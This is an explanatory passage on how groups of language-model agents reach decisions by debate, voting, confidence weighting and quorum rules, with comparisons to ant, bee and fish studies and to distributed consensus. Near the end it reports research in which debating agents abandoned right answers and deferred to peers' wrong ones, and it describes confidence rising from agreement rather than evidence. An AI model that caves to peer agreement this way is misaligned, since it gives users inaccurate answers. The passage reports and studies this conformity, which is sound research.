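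### Why plain debate leaves expected belief unchanged

The debate model of Choi and colleagues, described earlier, amounts to one urn per agent with v = 1 for every answer, right or wrong. An agent's chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the balls in its urn.

The core of the proof takes one line. Suppose an agent has S balls, of which a share p stands for the right answer, and reads n answers. If the agents it reads also give the right answer with average probability p, about np of those answers will be right. The expected share after the update is

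(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The new balls have the same expected mix as the old ones, so the agent's belief stays the same on average. A process with this property is called a martingale. The assumption that belief stays the same on average holds for copies of one model that start alike and read one another. When agents differ, a weak one can improve on average by reading better peers. Choi and colleagues show that even then, a measure of the group's collective belief stays constant.

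Suppose five copies of a model choose between two fixes, and each has ten balls, six of them for the right fix. On average, three of the five answers are right. Once each agent adds a ball for every answer, nine of its 15 balls are for the right fix, which is 60 percent as before. If all five answers are right, each agent's belief in the right fix rises to 73 percent. If only one is right, it falls to 47 percent, and the wrong fix is then more likely than the right one to gain further support.

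The group's vote can become less accurate even though each agent's expected belief stays the same. In this example, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3 percent of the time before the exchange and 67.5 percent after one round. By then all five have read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

### Debate and voting on seven benchmarks

Besides Qwen2.5-7B, Choi and colleagues tested another small model, Meta's Llama3.1-8B, and voting again beat debate on average. Five copies reached 72 percent accuracy by voting, 69 percent after two rounds of debate and 68 percent after five rounds. These averages combine quite different results, so the table separates two tests of calculation, simple arithmetic and the school mathematics test GSM8K, from the other five tests, which cover medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and human preferences between chatbot replies.

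| Model and method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one agent | 81.4% | 87.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen, vote of five | 99.0% | 94.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen, two rounds of debate | 76.0% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama, one agent | 73.2% | 73.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama, vote of five | 89.0% | 87.3% | 66.1% |
| Llama, two rounds of debate | 82.0% | 79.3% | 64.7% |

Voting's lead with Qwen came entirely from the two calculation tests. On arithmetic, debating agents did worse than a single agent, even though a vote on their first answers would have been right 99 percent of the time. On the other five tests, debate did slightly better than voting when the agents used Qwen and slightly worse when they used Llama, but differences this small could be chance. Debate therefore seems to have added little on most questions and made answers to some calculations much less accurate. A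 team would benefit from comparing the two methods on its own kind of task before relying on the average.

Choi and colleagues also tried changing how agents update their answers. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from 71 to 83 percent. No one can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows that the groups often found right answers and then abandoned them.

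Two practical substitutes favoured the majority answer. In one, agents kept an answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30 percent. Both improved on ordinary debate, reaching 75 to 76 percent accuracy after five rounds, but a vote on the agents' first answers reached 77 percent. Favouring the majority tends to keep the answer that the vote would have chosen, so it cannot help when only a minority gave the right answer.

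### Weighting answers by confidence

In several papers from 2026, researchers look for ways to give right answers an advantage. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, have each agent attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. In their version of the urn, more confident answers add more balls. They prove that expected belief in the right answer then rises from round to round if the agents are identical and all read one another, and if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

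Suppose 60 percent of the answers to a question are right, and the right answers have an average confidence of 8 while the wrong ones average 6. The right answers then contribute two-thirds of the added weight, and belief in the right answer tends to rise. If the wrong answers instead average 9 and the right ones 6, each side contributes half the weight, and belief in the right answer tends to fall from 60 towards 50 percent.

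Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the models for answering correctly and for stating high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong. The models trained in debates, so they could also learn how much to trust their peers' confidence scores.

Compared with majority voting, accuracy changed by between -0.1 and +6.2 points, with an average gain of 1.9 points over 16 combinations of model and test. Some of this gain may have come from the extra training, so Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to combine their peers' answers without rewarding accurate confidence. When both kinds of agents started from the same sort of varied answer pool, the reward for accurate confidence added 1.6 points on average. The gain is modest but appeared in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

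In a separate technique, the varied pool, the software samples ten answers and starts the debate with five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama. However, it also discards repeated answers, and a majority vote depends on how often each answer appears. A team that uses this technique should therefore keep the original counts.

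### Training agents to criticise

Agents can also favour the right answer by finding errors in one another's reasoning. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds such critiques to Choi and colleagues' model. After reading the other answers, an agent adds one set of balls for what its peers said and another for its own critique. Its expected belief in the right answer rises if that answer's share of the critique balls is larger than the agent's current belief in it. If the two are equal, expected belief stays constant, as in the original proof.

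In the example with five agents and ten balls each, suppose an agent's critique also adds five balls. If the critique only reflected the agent's current belief, three of those balls would go to the right fix. If four go there on average, belief in the right fix rises from 60 to 65 percent in the first round. With the same one-ball advantage, belief rises by another 3.3 percentage points in the second round and 2.5 in the third, because the urn already holds more balls each time. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debate often helps in early rounds and then stops helping.

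To improve the critique, they trained each model on its own conflicting solutions. The model solved a mathematics problem several times, then read two of its solutions and answered again. In the more successful version, the two solutions had the model's most common and second most common answers, in random order so that position gave no clue. The model earned a reward only if its final answer was correct.

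Groups of five were then tested on four mathematics benchmarks. After ordinary training in mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.6 points lower with one round of debate than with voting. After the new training, it scored 4.9 points higher with debate. The corresponding margins for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base were 0.1 and 3.5 points.

The gains were uneven. On the 500 questions of MATH500, debate beat the vote by 0.2 points with the trained 8B model and trailed it by 1.1 points with the 4B model. The larger gains came from competition problems, including two sets of 30 questions each, so the averages depend heavily on a few problems. The training also relied on problems whose answers software could check. A team that repairs payment systems would need a large set of past incidents with known causes to train its agents this way.

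### Selecting answers by checking them

Criticism can help only if someone has proposed the right answer. According to *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), debate improves the result when it recovers a right answer that the first vote rejected or produces one that no agent gave at first, and worsens it when it overturns a vote that was right.

Suppose the first vote is right in 70 of 100 incidents. In another 15, some agent has the right fix but is outvoted, and in the last 15 no agent has it. If, after debate, the group adopts six of the outvoted fixes but abandons five of the 70 correct decisions, and still finds no right fix in the last 15 incidents, the net gain is one incident. Recovering 40 percent of the outvoted fixes barely makes up for losing about 7 percent of the correct decisions, because there were far more correct decisions to begin with.

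In their version of the urn, checking an answer adds balls to those from the agents' votes. Belief in the right answer increases only if its share of the added balls is larger than its current share. To overtake a more popular wrong answer, it must gain enough extra balls from checking to more than close the gap. If the wrong fix has four balls and the right one has two, checking must add over two more balls for the right fix than for the wrong one. The urn model assumes that agents can recognise good evidence, so Zhao and colleagues tested this with the language models Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B.

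They chose debates in which the agents had proposed at least one right and one wrong answer. They kept these proposals fixed and changed only the messages that one agent read from its peers. In one test, they removed the stated answers from a correct and an incorrect argument of equal length. The correct argument left the agent more inclined towards the right answer on both question sets and with both models. The models were therefore responding to the reasoning, which Choi and colleagues' proof leaves out, as well as to the number of supporters.

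In another test, three messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5 to 65.5 percent. This shows that agents can use good evidence when they receive it. In a real debate, however, the messages may support the wrong answer.

The gains in full debates were smaller. Zhao and colleagues made varied agents by slightly altering a model's internal weights, then chose four that tended to solve different questions. Over five runs, these groups beat ordinary debate by about 1 to 2 points. The exchange between agents was useful in these tests. A final judging step raised accuracy only from 76.1 to 76.5 percent when applied to the agents' first answers, but accuracy reached 78.5 percent when the same step followed three rounds of debate.

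Even ordinary debate among four agents beat a vote on 20 sampled answers, by 3.2 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.9 with OLMo3-7B. This contrasts with Choi and colleagues' result, but most of Qwen3-4B's lead came from a single set of 60 moral questions. Under the same debate procedure, the older Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, while Qwen3-4B gained consistently. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and more capable ones may judge arguments better. A team that replaces its models should therefore compare debate with voting again.

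### When confidence rises on wrong answers

Confidence weighting depends on right answers getting higher confidence scores than wrong answers to the same question. Tests often measure whether confidence predicts accuracy across different questions, which is easier to achieve. A model that is confident and right on easy questions, and unsure and wrong on hard ones, can do well on such a test even if its confidence doesn't help choose between two answers to the same hard question.

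In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote, rather than by asking it how confident it was. In 2,000 answers to mathematics problems from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy was 85.5 percent when the least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9 percent when that probability was below 0.5. About one in seven of the most confident answers was therefore still wrong. If the agents are copies of one model, several may give the same wrong answer with equal confidence, and weighting answers by confidence would then strengthen their shared error.

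Yoa and colleagues use this signal to decide whether to consult other agents. One agent answers alone and asks a peer only if it is uncertain. With Gemini on the MATH-500 problems, this method reached 87.2 percent accuracy using about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote of seven reached 86.4 percent with 5,200 tokens, and a debate among three agents reached 74.8 percent with 11,800. With GPT-4.1 mini, the accuracy of all the methods was within about a percentage point. The savings in tokens are clearer than the gain in accuracy, and no peer checks a wrong answer if the first agent is confident in it.

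During a debate, confidence can also rise because other agents agree. In the earlier urn example, a round with only one right answer out of five raises each agent's belief in the wrong fix from 40 to 53 percent. If the agents then report this belief as their confidence, and the software weights their answers by it, the same four wrong answers count twice, first by adding to the wrong fix's support and then by making each new vote for it weigh more. Runaway popularity could follow even though no agent has found new evidence.

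Zhu and colleagues' training counteracts this by reducing an agent's reward when it is confident but wrong. In their experiments, agents with the full training corrected more wrong answers during the debate than ordinary agents did. Overall accuracy does not show whether confidence still rises on the questions where the group stays wrong, and Zhu and colleagues list poor calibration as a remaining risk.

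An auditor can use past cases with known answers to check whether the agents' confidence reflects evidence or agreement. For each round, the auditor would average the agents' confidence separately for right and wrong answers to the same question. If both averages rise over the rounds, the scores probably reflect agreement more than evidence. A simple precaution is to use the confidence each agent recorded with its independent vote, and to let an agent raise it only after a new check, such as a log query.

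### Counting silence as groups grow

Agents in a large group see more endorsements and alarms, including more mistaken ones. The sulphur mollies described earlier seem to cope with this, since larger shoals responded faster to real attacks without responding more often to harmless birds. Kilpatrick (2026) proposes in *Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape* that each fish also learns from neighbours that stay still. If the attack were real, some of those neighbours would probably have fled already.

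In Kilpatrick's model, a fish gathers noisy evidence and flees when its belief in a threat reaches a threshold θ. A neighbour's flight raises this belief at once, while a neighbour's stillness gradually lowers it. The social discounting rate, α, sets how quickly. At α = 0 the fish ignores stillness, and at α = 1 stillness lowers its belief as fast as its own evidence of a real threat raises it. To keep false alarms as rare as for a lone fish with threshold θ₁, a group in which each fish watches K others needs a threshold of about

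(θ₁ + ln K) / (1 + α).

A lone fish with a false-alarm rate of 2.8 percent has a threshold of 3.6. With 20 neighbours, fish that ignore stillness would have to raise it to 6.6, so they would respond late. At α = 0.95, a threshold of 3.4 is enough, and a group of 20 detects a real threat in about half the time. If the threshold stays at 3.6, α has to rise as the group grows, from 0.54 with seven neighbours to 0.84 with 20. Beyond about 36 neighbours, discounting alone cannot prevent extra false alarms.

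Kilpatrick estimated α at 0.95 from how often and how fast shoals of mollies dived in response to 177 attacks and 81 harmless flights. The estimate is indirect because no one observed how individual fish used their neighbours' stillness. There was also too little data to show that shoal size affected responses to attacks and false alarms differently.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents, though Kilpatrick did not test any. Suppose five agents read the same database log. Each reports a fault 70 percent of the time if there is one and 10 percent of the time if there is none. One agent's report alone favours a fault by seven to one. If the other four have finished reading and found nothing, each of their results divides those odds by three, so the combined evidence is about 12 to one against a fault.

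This calculation assumes that the agents make independent errors. If they all tend to overlook the same kind of fault, four negative results are much weaker evidence. It also assumes that the silent agents looked in the right place. An agent that is still working, has crashed or was reading a different log provides no evidence about the database. The software should therefore have agents report what they checked even when they find nothing, and should never treat a missing message as a negative result.

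## Choosing how many agents must agree

Recruitment and debate shift support between options, but the group still needs a rule for when an option has enough support to act on. The best quorum, or number of agents that must agree, depends on how reliable the agents are, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and whether agents check an option before agreeing to it.

### The shape of a quorum response

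Sumpter and Pratt (2009), in *Quorum responses and consensus decision making*, argue that fast and accurate group decisions depend on the quorum response, the sharp rise in the probability of committing as supporters accumulate. One formula for such a response is

probability of committing = x^k / (x^k + T^k),

where x is the number of supporters. T is the threshold, the number of supporters at which the probability is one half. The exponent k sets how steeply the probability rises around T. The table shows the effect of k when T is 10.

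| Supporters | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | Very large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 100% |
| 20 | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% |

With k = 1, three mistaken scouts would persuade nearly a quarter of the nestmates that respond to them, while 20 scouts at an excellent site would leave a third uncommitted. With k = 4, three scouts would persuade almost nobody and 20 would persuade almost everyone. A steep response therefore filters out mistakes by a few scouts and keeps the group together once many scouts agree. But this works only if T is high enough. With k = 4 and T = 2, the three mistaken scouts would persuade 84 percent.

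If code makes the group act as soon as three agents agree, k is very large, because the group never acts at two votes and always acts at three. Franks and colleagues model the ants' switch to carrying in the same all-or-nothing way. In a debate, though, each language model also has its own tendency to follow its peers, with a T and a k that no designer chose. A team can estimate both by showing an agent the same question with zero to ten invented endorsements of a wrong answer and recording how often it switches.

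According to *The relative contribution of acoustic signals versus movement cues in group coordination*, biologists mostly study quorums where animals decide whether to change what they are doing, and less often where they choose among many options. For example, Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012), in *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, found that sticklebacks followed others to a food patch, and later away from it, once a threshold number of fish had set off. A group of AI agents often faces both kinds of decision. The five agents repairing the payment service have to pick one of three fixes and decide whether they know enough to apply any of them.

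### How ants and bees set the threshold

In *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making* (2003), Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues studied what rock ants gain and lose by lowering their quorum in harsh conditions. The colonies chose faster but were less discriminating than in calm conditions. They had found all the available nests before they began to move, so their mistakes were errors of judgement. The lower quorum left less time for the better nest to gain more support than the others.

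Masuda and colleagues produced the same tradeoff in simulated colonies of 100 ants by varying the quorum. Without randomness, the colony in their model always chooses the good nest. With randomness, the poor nest can gain an early lead by chance, and a high quorum improves accuracy only because it allows more time, which tends to erase that lead. If the agents in an AI group consistently prefer the wrong option, a higher quorum will delay the decision without correcting it.

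In *A tunable algorithm for collective decision-making* (2006), Pratt and Sumpter studied how colonies of a related ant, *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, moved when a crisis forced them out of their nest and when the nest was intact and they could take their time. The ants followed the same procedure in both situations, including a quorum rule, but varied how quickly they searched for sites and accepted them. A designer likewise controls both how many agents must agree and how much evidence each agent needs before it endorses a fix. A team that relaxes both during an outage may lose more accuracy than it meant to.

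Passino and Seeley (2006) simulated a swarm in *Modeling and analysis of nest-site selection by honeybee swarms*, varying the quorum and the rate at which scouts' dances decline. They concluded that the values found in real swarms balance a quick choice against a high chance of choosing the best site. The simulated swarms were choosing tree cavities, so the bees' quorum of 10 to 15 or more scouts doesn't show how many AI agents should have to agree.

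*Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants* explains that the ants use a quorum both to pool their opinions of a nest and to trigger the move, in which they carry nestmates there. Engineers can separate choosing an action from putting it fully into effect. They could let three of five agents choose a rollback to try on one server, and require a fourth to agree before applying it to every server.

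#### Counting supporters who can leave

The 2015 experiment by Franks and colleagues tested whether a quorum can average evidence that keeps changing. They gave 30 ant colonies a choice between a nest of constant, mediocre quality and one that alternated between good and poor within every ten minutes. Ants prefer dark cavities, and a red filter on the roof makes a nest dark to them, so the researchers changed the nest's quality by adding or removing the filter.

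Among the colonies that made a choice, the estimated probability of choosing the fluctuating nest was 81 percent when it was good three-quarters of the time, 48 percent when good half the time, and 33 percent when good a quarter of the time. Only the difference between 81 and 33 percent was statistically significant. Ants gathered in the nest while it was good and left while it was poor, so the number inside followed its average quality without any ant calculating an average.

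This works because an ant quorum depends on how many ants are present at the moment. If software counts every endorsement a fix has ever received, a fix that looks good only in brief spells will eventually reach any threshold. The software should therefore remove an endorsement when the agent that gave it no longer supports the fix.

The number of ants present when carrying began ranged from 4 to 18 and was higher in larger colonies. In 16 of the 60 trials, neither nest reached a quorum within three hours. The ants could tolerate this, but an operations team needs to decide beforehand what happens if its agents never reach the quorum.

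### The best quorum for yes-or-no judgements

In Condorcet's theorem, described earlier, each voter has a single probability of being right. A reviewer checking a software change can make two mistakes, missing a real defect or flagging a sound change, and these are rarely equally likely or equally harmful. The best quorum depends on how likely and how harmful each mistake is.

Suppose seven agents independently review each change. Each agent flags a defective change with probability 0.7 and a sound one with probability 0.2. The table shows the results when the software blocks a change after a given number of flags. The last two columns give the weighted total of mistakes over 100 changes, half of them defective, counting each false alarm as one unit.

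| Flags needed | Defects caught | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 42.3% | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 97.1% | 14.8% | 8.8 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 87.4% | 3.3% | 8.0 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 64.7% | 0.5% | 17.9 | 176.7 |

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best quorum is four flags, slightly ahead of three. If a miss is ten times as bad, three is best, and it stays best for any ratio between about 1.2 and 11, so the team doesn't need a precise estimate. Requiring all seven reviewers to agree would be a poor choice in either case, because it would catch only 8 percent of the defects.

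These results follow from the odds that a change is defective. Each flag multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each all-clear multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If half of all changes are defective, three flags and four all-clears give odds of 0.85 to 1, so a defect is slightly less likely than not. Four flags and three all-clears give 7.9 to 1. If only one change in 20 is defective, the odds start at 1 to 19, and four flags and three all-clears raise them to only 0.42 to 1. The best quorum is then five, if missing a defect is as bad as blocking a sound change. A team that copies its quorum from a test set with many defects may therefore block too many sound changes in ordinary use.

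Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) show in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that a large enough group makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than one member would if the quorum, as a share of the group, lies between one member's false-positive rate and true-positive rate. For the seven reviewers, the share has to lie between 20 and 70 percent. In a large group of such reviewers, about 70 percent flag a real defect and about 20 percent flag a sound change, so any quorum between these shares separates the two cases.

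Small groups need more care, because a threshold inside the range can still increase false alarms. Requiring two flags from seven reviewers (29 percent) gives a false alarm rate of 42 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single reviewer. With 70 reviewers and the same share, 20 flags, the rate would fall below 6 percent. All these figures assume that the reviewers make independent errors.

#### When each judge already allows for the costs

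A simple majority fails when both rates are above one half or both are below it. Marshall and colleagues show how this can happen even if every member judges as well as it can. In their model, each member receives a noisy signal, such as the volume of a sound that might come from a predator, and answers "yes" if the signal exceeds a cutoff. The member sets the cutoff to minimise its own expected loss.

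In one of their examples, the true answer is "yes" 70 percent of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The best cutoff for a single member is then quite low. Their settings imply that a member using it answers "yes" in 91 percent of cases where "yes" is correct and 64 percent of cases where it is wrong, and is right 75 percent of the time overall. Most members of a large group will therefore answer "yes" whatever the truth, so the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, which is worse than one member alone. With a quorum of 75 percent, which lies between 64 and 91, accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

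In another example, "yes" is again the true answer 70 percent of the time, but a false "yes" is ten times as bad as a false "no". Each member becomes so cautious that it answers "yes" only 17 percent of the time when that is correct and 2.5 percent of the time when it is wrong. A large group deciding by majority then almost never answers "yes", so it is right 30 percent of the time. Marshall and colleagues restored the group's accuracy with a quorum of 3.5 percent.

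When false alarms are more harmful, the best quorum here is lower, whereas for the seven code reviewers it was higher. The reviewers' rates were fixed, so changing the quorum was the only way to account for the harm. Marshall and colleagues' group members had already become more cautious in response to it, so a lower quorum is needed to compensate for their caution.

Designers of AI groups can easily correct for false alarms twice, once in the prompt and again in the quorum. Suppose a prompt tells the seven reviewers to flag only serious, certain defects, and each now flags 40 percent of real defects and 2 percent of sound changes. If the team also requires four flags, the group catches only 29 percent of defects. With two flags, it catches 84 percent and blocks fewer than 1 percent of sound changes. A team should measure both rates again whenever it changes the prompt or the model, before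 choosing the quorum.

### Voting and consensus among language models

Many AI groups have to come up with an answer, not just say yes or no as code reviewers do. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways for three debating agents to settle on an answer. The agents all ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model, and each had a different expert persona.

Under the three consensus rules, the agents worked towards one shared solution, and each said whether it agreed with the previous message. The debate ended when more than 50 percent, more than 66 percent or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. Under the four voting rules, the agents kept several solutions open during the discussion and then voted. The four rules respectively had each agent cast one vote, rank the solutions, divide 25 points among them or approve as many as it liked.

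The table compares the average scores with those of one agent told to reason step by step. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases because agreeable agents often approved every answer.

| Task | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
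| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. They suggest that repeated checks help agents catch small factual errors, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. The evidence for voting on reasoning tasks is uneven. Voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points across the three reasoning tasks, but the margin was 26.4 points on the murder mysteries and only 0.2 on StrategyQA. Consensus beat voting by about 3 points on knowledge tasks, but results often varied by 2 or 3 points from run to run.

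The number of agents that had to agree made little difference. On MMLU-Pro, for example, consensus scored 36.4 with the majority rule and 36.3 with unanimity. Read literally, the 50 and 66 percent rules both required two of the three agents, since two of three is 66.7 percent. Their scores on StrategyQA still differed by 3.5 points, which suggests roughly how much chance affects these comparisons. Stricter agreement did help on reading questions whose text contained no answer, where an agent should decline to answer.

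How the agents produced their answers may therefore matter more than how many must agree. Under consensus, they worked on a shared draft, so two agents who agreed might have been endorsing the same agent's idea. When Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent draft its own answer before discussion, performance improved by up to 3.3 percent.

Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, but these averages are a poor measure of their speed because the agents could not vote until they had finished three rounds. That wait may have been unnecessary, since accuracy on StrategyQA tended to fall slightly as the researchers increased the discussion before the vote from one round to ten. Adding agents tended to raise accuracy slightly.

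### Stopping once the majority is settled

A group that votes independently can often stop early without changing its answer. Once five of nine agents have given the same answer, the other four cannot outvote them. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to save model calls. Its software consults five agents first, then adds one at a time until some answer has five votes. If no answer gets five, it takes the most common of the nine answers.

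The test of the rule used nine models from six developers and six sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. A full vote of nine reached 86.4 percent accuracy. The early-stopping rule reached the same accuracy with an average of 6.1 agents, 32 percent fewer. Five agents picked at random, with no check for a majority, reached 84.4 percent.

Most of the saving came from stopping early, since consulting agents in random order already cut the average to 6.5 agents. The software's ranking put first the agents that had most often agreed with the group's earlier answers. This measures conformity as well as reliability, because an agent also ranks higher when it makes the same mistake as the others. The ranking did no harm here because the rule gives the same answer as a full vote in any order. With a quorum of three out of nine, the agents consulted first could decide the outcome,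 so a team would need to rank them by their accuracy on cases with known answers.

The savings were largest on easy questions. The first five agents agreed unanimously on 90 percent of the questions in AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and on 69 percent in MMLU. Making fewer calls can still take longer, because agents six to nine answer one after another. A hard question may need five successive steps, while a full vote needs one. Starting all nine agents at once and canceling the rest when five agree reduces the wait but saves fewer tokens.

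### Requiring agreement to last

Early stopping is safe in a vote because the agents don't revise their answers. In a debate they do, so *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* uses a procedure called Aegean with two settings, α and β. The debate stops once at least α agents give the same answer and that answer keeps this level of support for β successive rounds.

One agent acts as leader. It sends out the task, collects solutions from a majority of the agents, and shares these solutions and the reasoning behind them with everyone. Each agent then sends back a revised solution. The leader repeats this until an answer satisfies both conditions. The standard version has three agents, sets α and β to 2, and ends the debate after at most five rounds.

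The researchers illustrate the rule with a problem about prime numbers whose answer is 13. In the first round the agents answer 17, 17 and 13. An ordinary majority vote would return 17, but Aegean only records that 17 has had a majority for one round. After reading the others' reasoning, the first agent corrects an arithmetic mistake, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. The majority is now for 13, so the count restarts at one. In the third round 13 still has two supporters, so the leader returns it.

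The second round helps only if an agent corrects the mistake in time. If the third agent had instead deferred to the majority, all three would have answered 17 in the second round, and Aegean would have returned 17 with apparently stronger support. The rule tests whether agreement lasts, which can also happen when agents conform to one another on a wrong answer.

#### What the extra round costs and gains

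On the school mathematics test GSM8K, three agents with β = 1 reached 85 percent accuracy in 4.8 seconds per problem. With β = 2, which adds one confirming round, accuracy rose to about 98 percent. Raising β to 4 increased the time to 9.7 seconds without improving accuracy further.

The researchers varied α, the number of agents that must agree, in a group of five different models solving olympiad mathematics problems. At α = 1, the group took 17 seconds and got almost nothing right, because the rule accepted whichever answer came first. At α = 3, accuracy was about 43 percent and the average time was 1,346 seconds. Requiring all five to agree left accuracy unchanged but raised the time to 1,695 seconds and token use from 127,000 to 143,000. A majority was enough here, though this test covered only one set of models and one kind of problem.

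Aegean also saves time within each round by not waiting for the slowest agent. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the fastest of three commercial models took 5.8 seconds per round, the middle one 29.4 and the slowest 370.6. A group that needs two matching answers can sometimes continue after 29 seconds instead of six minutes. But the slowest agent may be slow because it is reasoning more thoroughly, in which case the rule regularly leaves out the best judgement.

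The researchers compared Aegean with a debate that waits for every agent, runs for a set number of rounds and then takes a majority vote. With GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Aegean cut the average time from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on GSM8K and from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds on the olympiad problems. On the researchers' own servers, Aegean was between 1.2 and 20 times as fast. The largest speedup came on AIME problems under heavy load, when requests to the debate system queued up.

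Aegean cut token use by a much larger share on easy problems than on hard ones. It used 1,300 tokens per GSM8K problem, compared with 5,700 for the fixed debate, and 64,800 per olympiad problem, compared with 73,800. Accuracy fell from 98 to 97 percent on GSM8K and from 49.5 to 47 percent on the olympiad problems. On AIME, both methods reached 60 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the best single model.

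These results show that Aegean is a better way to end a debate than a fixed number of rounds. But the comparison leaves out a simple vote on the agents' first answers, so we can't tell whether the debate was worth having. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, such a vote did at least as well as debate on average. It would be the natural baseline for Aegean on GSM8K, where a vote needs only one round and Aegean needs at least two.

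### Whether agents keep right answers

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* also offers a proof that the quality of Aegean's answers never falls from one round to the next. The proof rests on the assumption that an agent, after reading a set of solutions, produces one at least as good as the best in the set. The result follows by applying this assumption to each round.

The assumption is very strong. On a question with one right answer, it means that if any solution in the set is right, every agent that reads the set will then be right. A single correct agent would convert all the others in one exchange, and no agent would ever abandon a right answer for a wrong one, so there would be little need to count votes or wait for stable agreement.

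To test the assumption, the researchers had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B, exchange solutions.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| MMLU | 43% | 79% | 62% | 63% |
| AIME | 3% | 54.4% | 70% | 72% |

They take these results as support, since the weak model improved a lot and the strong one stayed about the same. The exchange clearly helped, but the AIME result contradicts the assumption as stated. Llama read solutions that were right 70 percent of the time, so it should have been right at least as often afterwards. It reached only 54.4 percent, so on at least 15 percent of the problems it read a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer. On GSM8K it fell short by two points.

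The averages could also hide right answers that the model abandoned. DeepSeek changed its answer on 10 of the 90 AIME problems and its accuracy rose by two points, so it may have corrected several mistakes while giving up some right answers. Checking this would require results for each problem. The test also used only one pair of models, with very different abilities, so it doesn't show what happens when one correct agent faces several peers that agree on a wrong answer.

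Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied such larger groups in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, running debates among different mixtures of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions of common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. Debate sometimes lowered accuracy, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Agents often switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading their peers' responses, and tended to agree rather than challenge bad reasoning. Choi and colleagues' debates, described earlier, showed the same weakness.

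The two sets of results are compatible. DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason at length before it answers and faced only one, much weaker peer, both of which made it easier to resist that peer's influence. The models in Wynn and colleagues' debates were weaker and faced more pressure to conform. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current models may be better at keeping their correct answers. But the proof requires that no agent ever abandons a correct answer, so even a high success rate would not satisfy it.

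Further rounds of debate can fail to improve accuracy even if agents only occasionally abandon right answers. Suppose that in each round, agents with a wrong answer correct it 30 percent of the time, and agents with a right answer abandon it 10 percent of the time. The share of agents with a right answer then moves towards 75 percent, rising if it starts at 60 percent and falling if it starts at 80 percent. This long-run share is the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A team can measure both rates on past incidents and skip the debate when its agents' first answers are right more often than this.

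### Crashed machines and mistaken agents

Aegean takes part of its design from distributed consensus, an older field of computer science in which several machines must agree on a value even if some of them fail. Engineers in that field use quorums to make sure that a decision survives a crash, not to check whether the decision is a good one. For example, a database company that keeps five copies of a customer's balance uses a quorum so that every copy records the same payments in the same order.

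A system usually needs 2f + 1 machines and a quorum of f + 1 to tolerate f crashed machines. With five machines and a quorum of three, two can crash and the rest can still decide. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, so a later quorum always includes a machine that has a record of the earlier decision.

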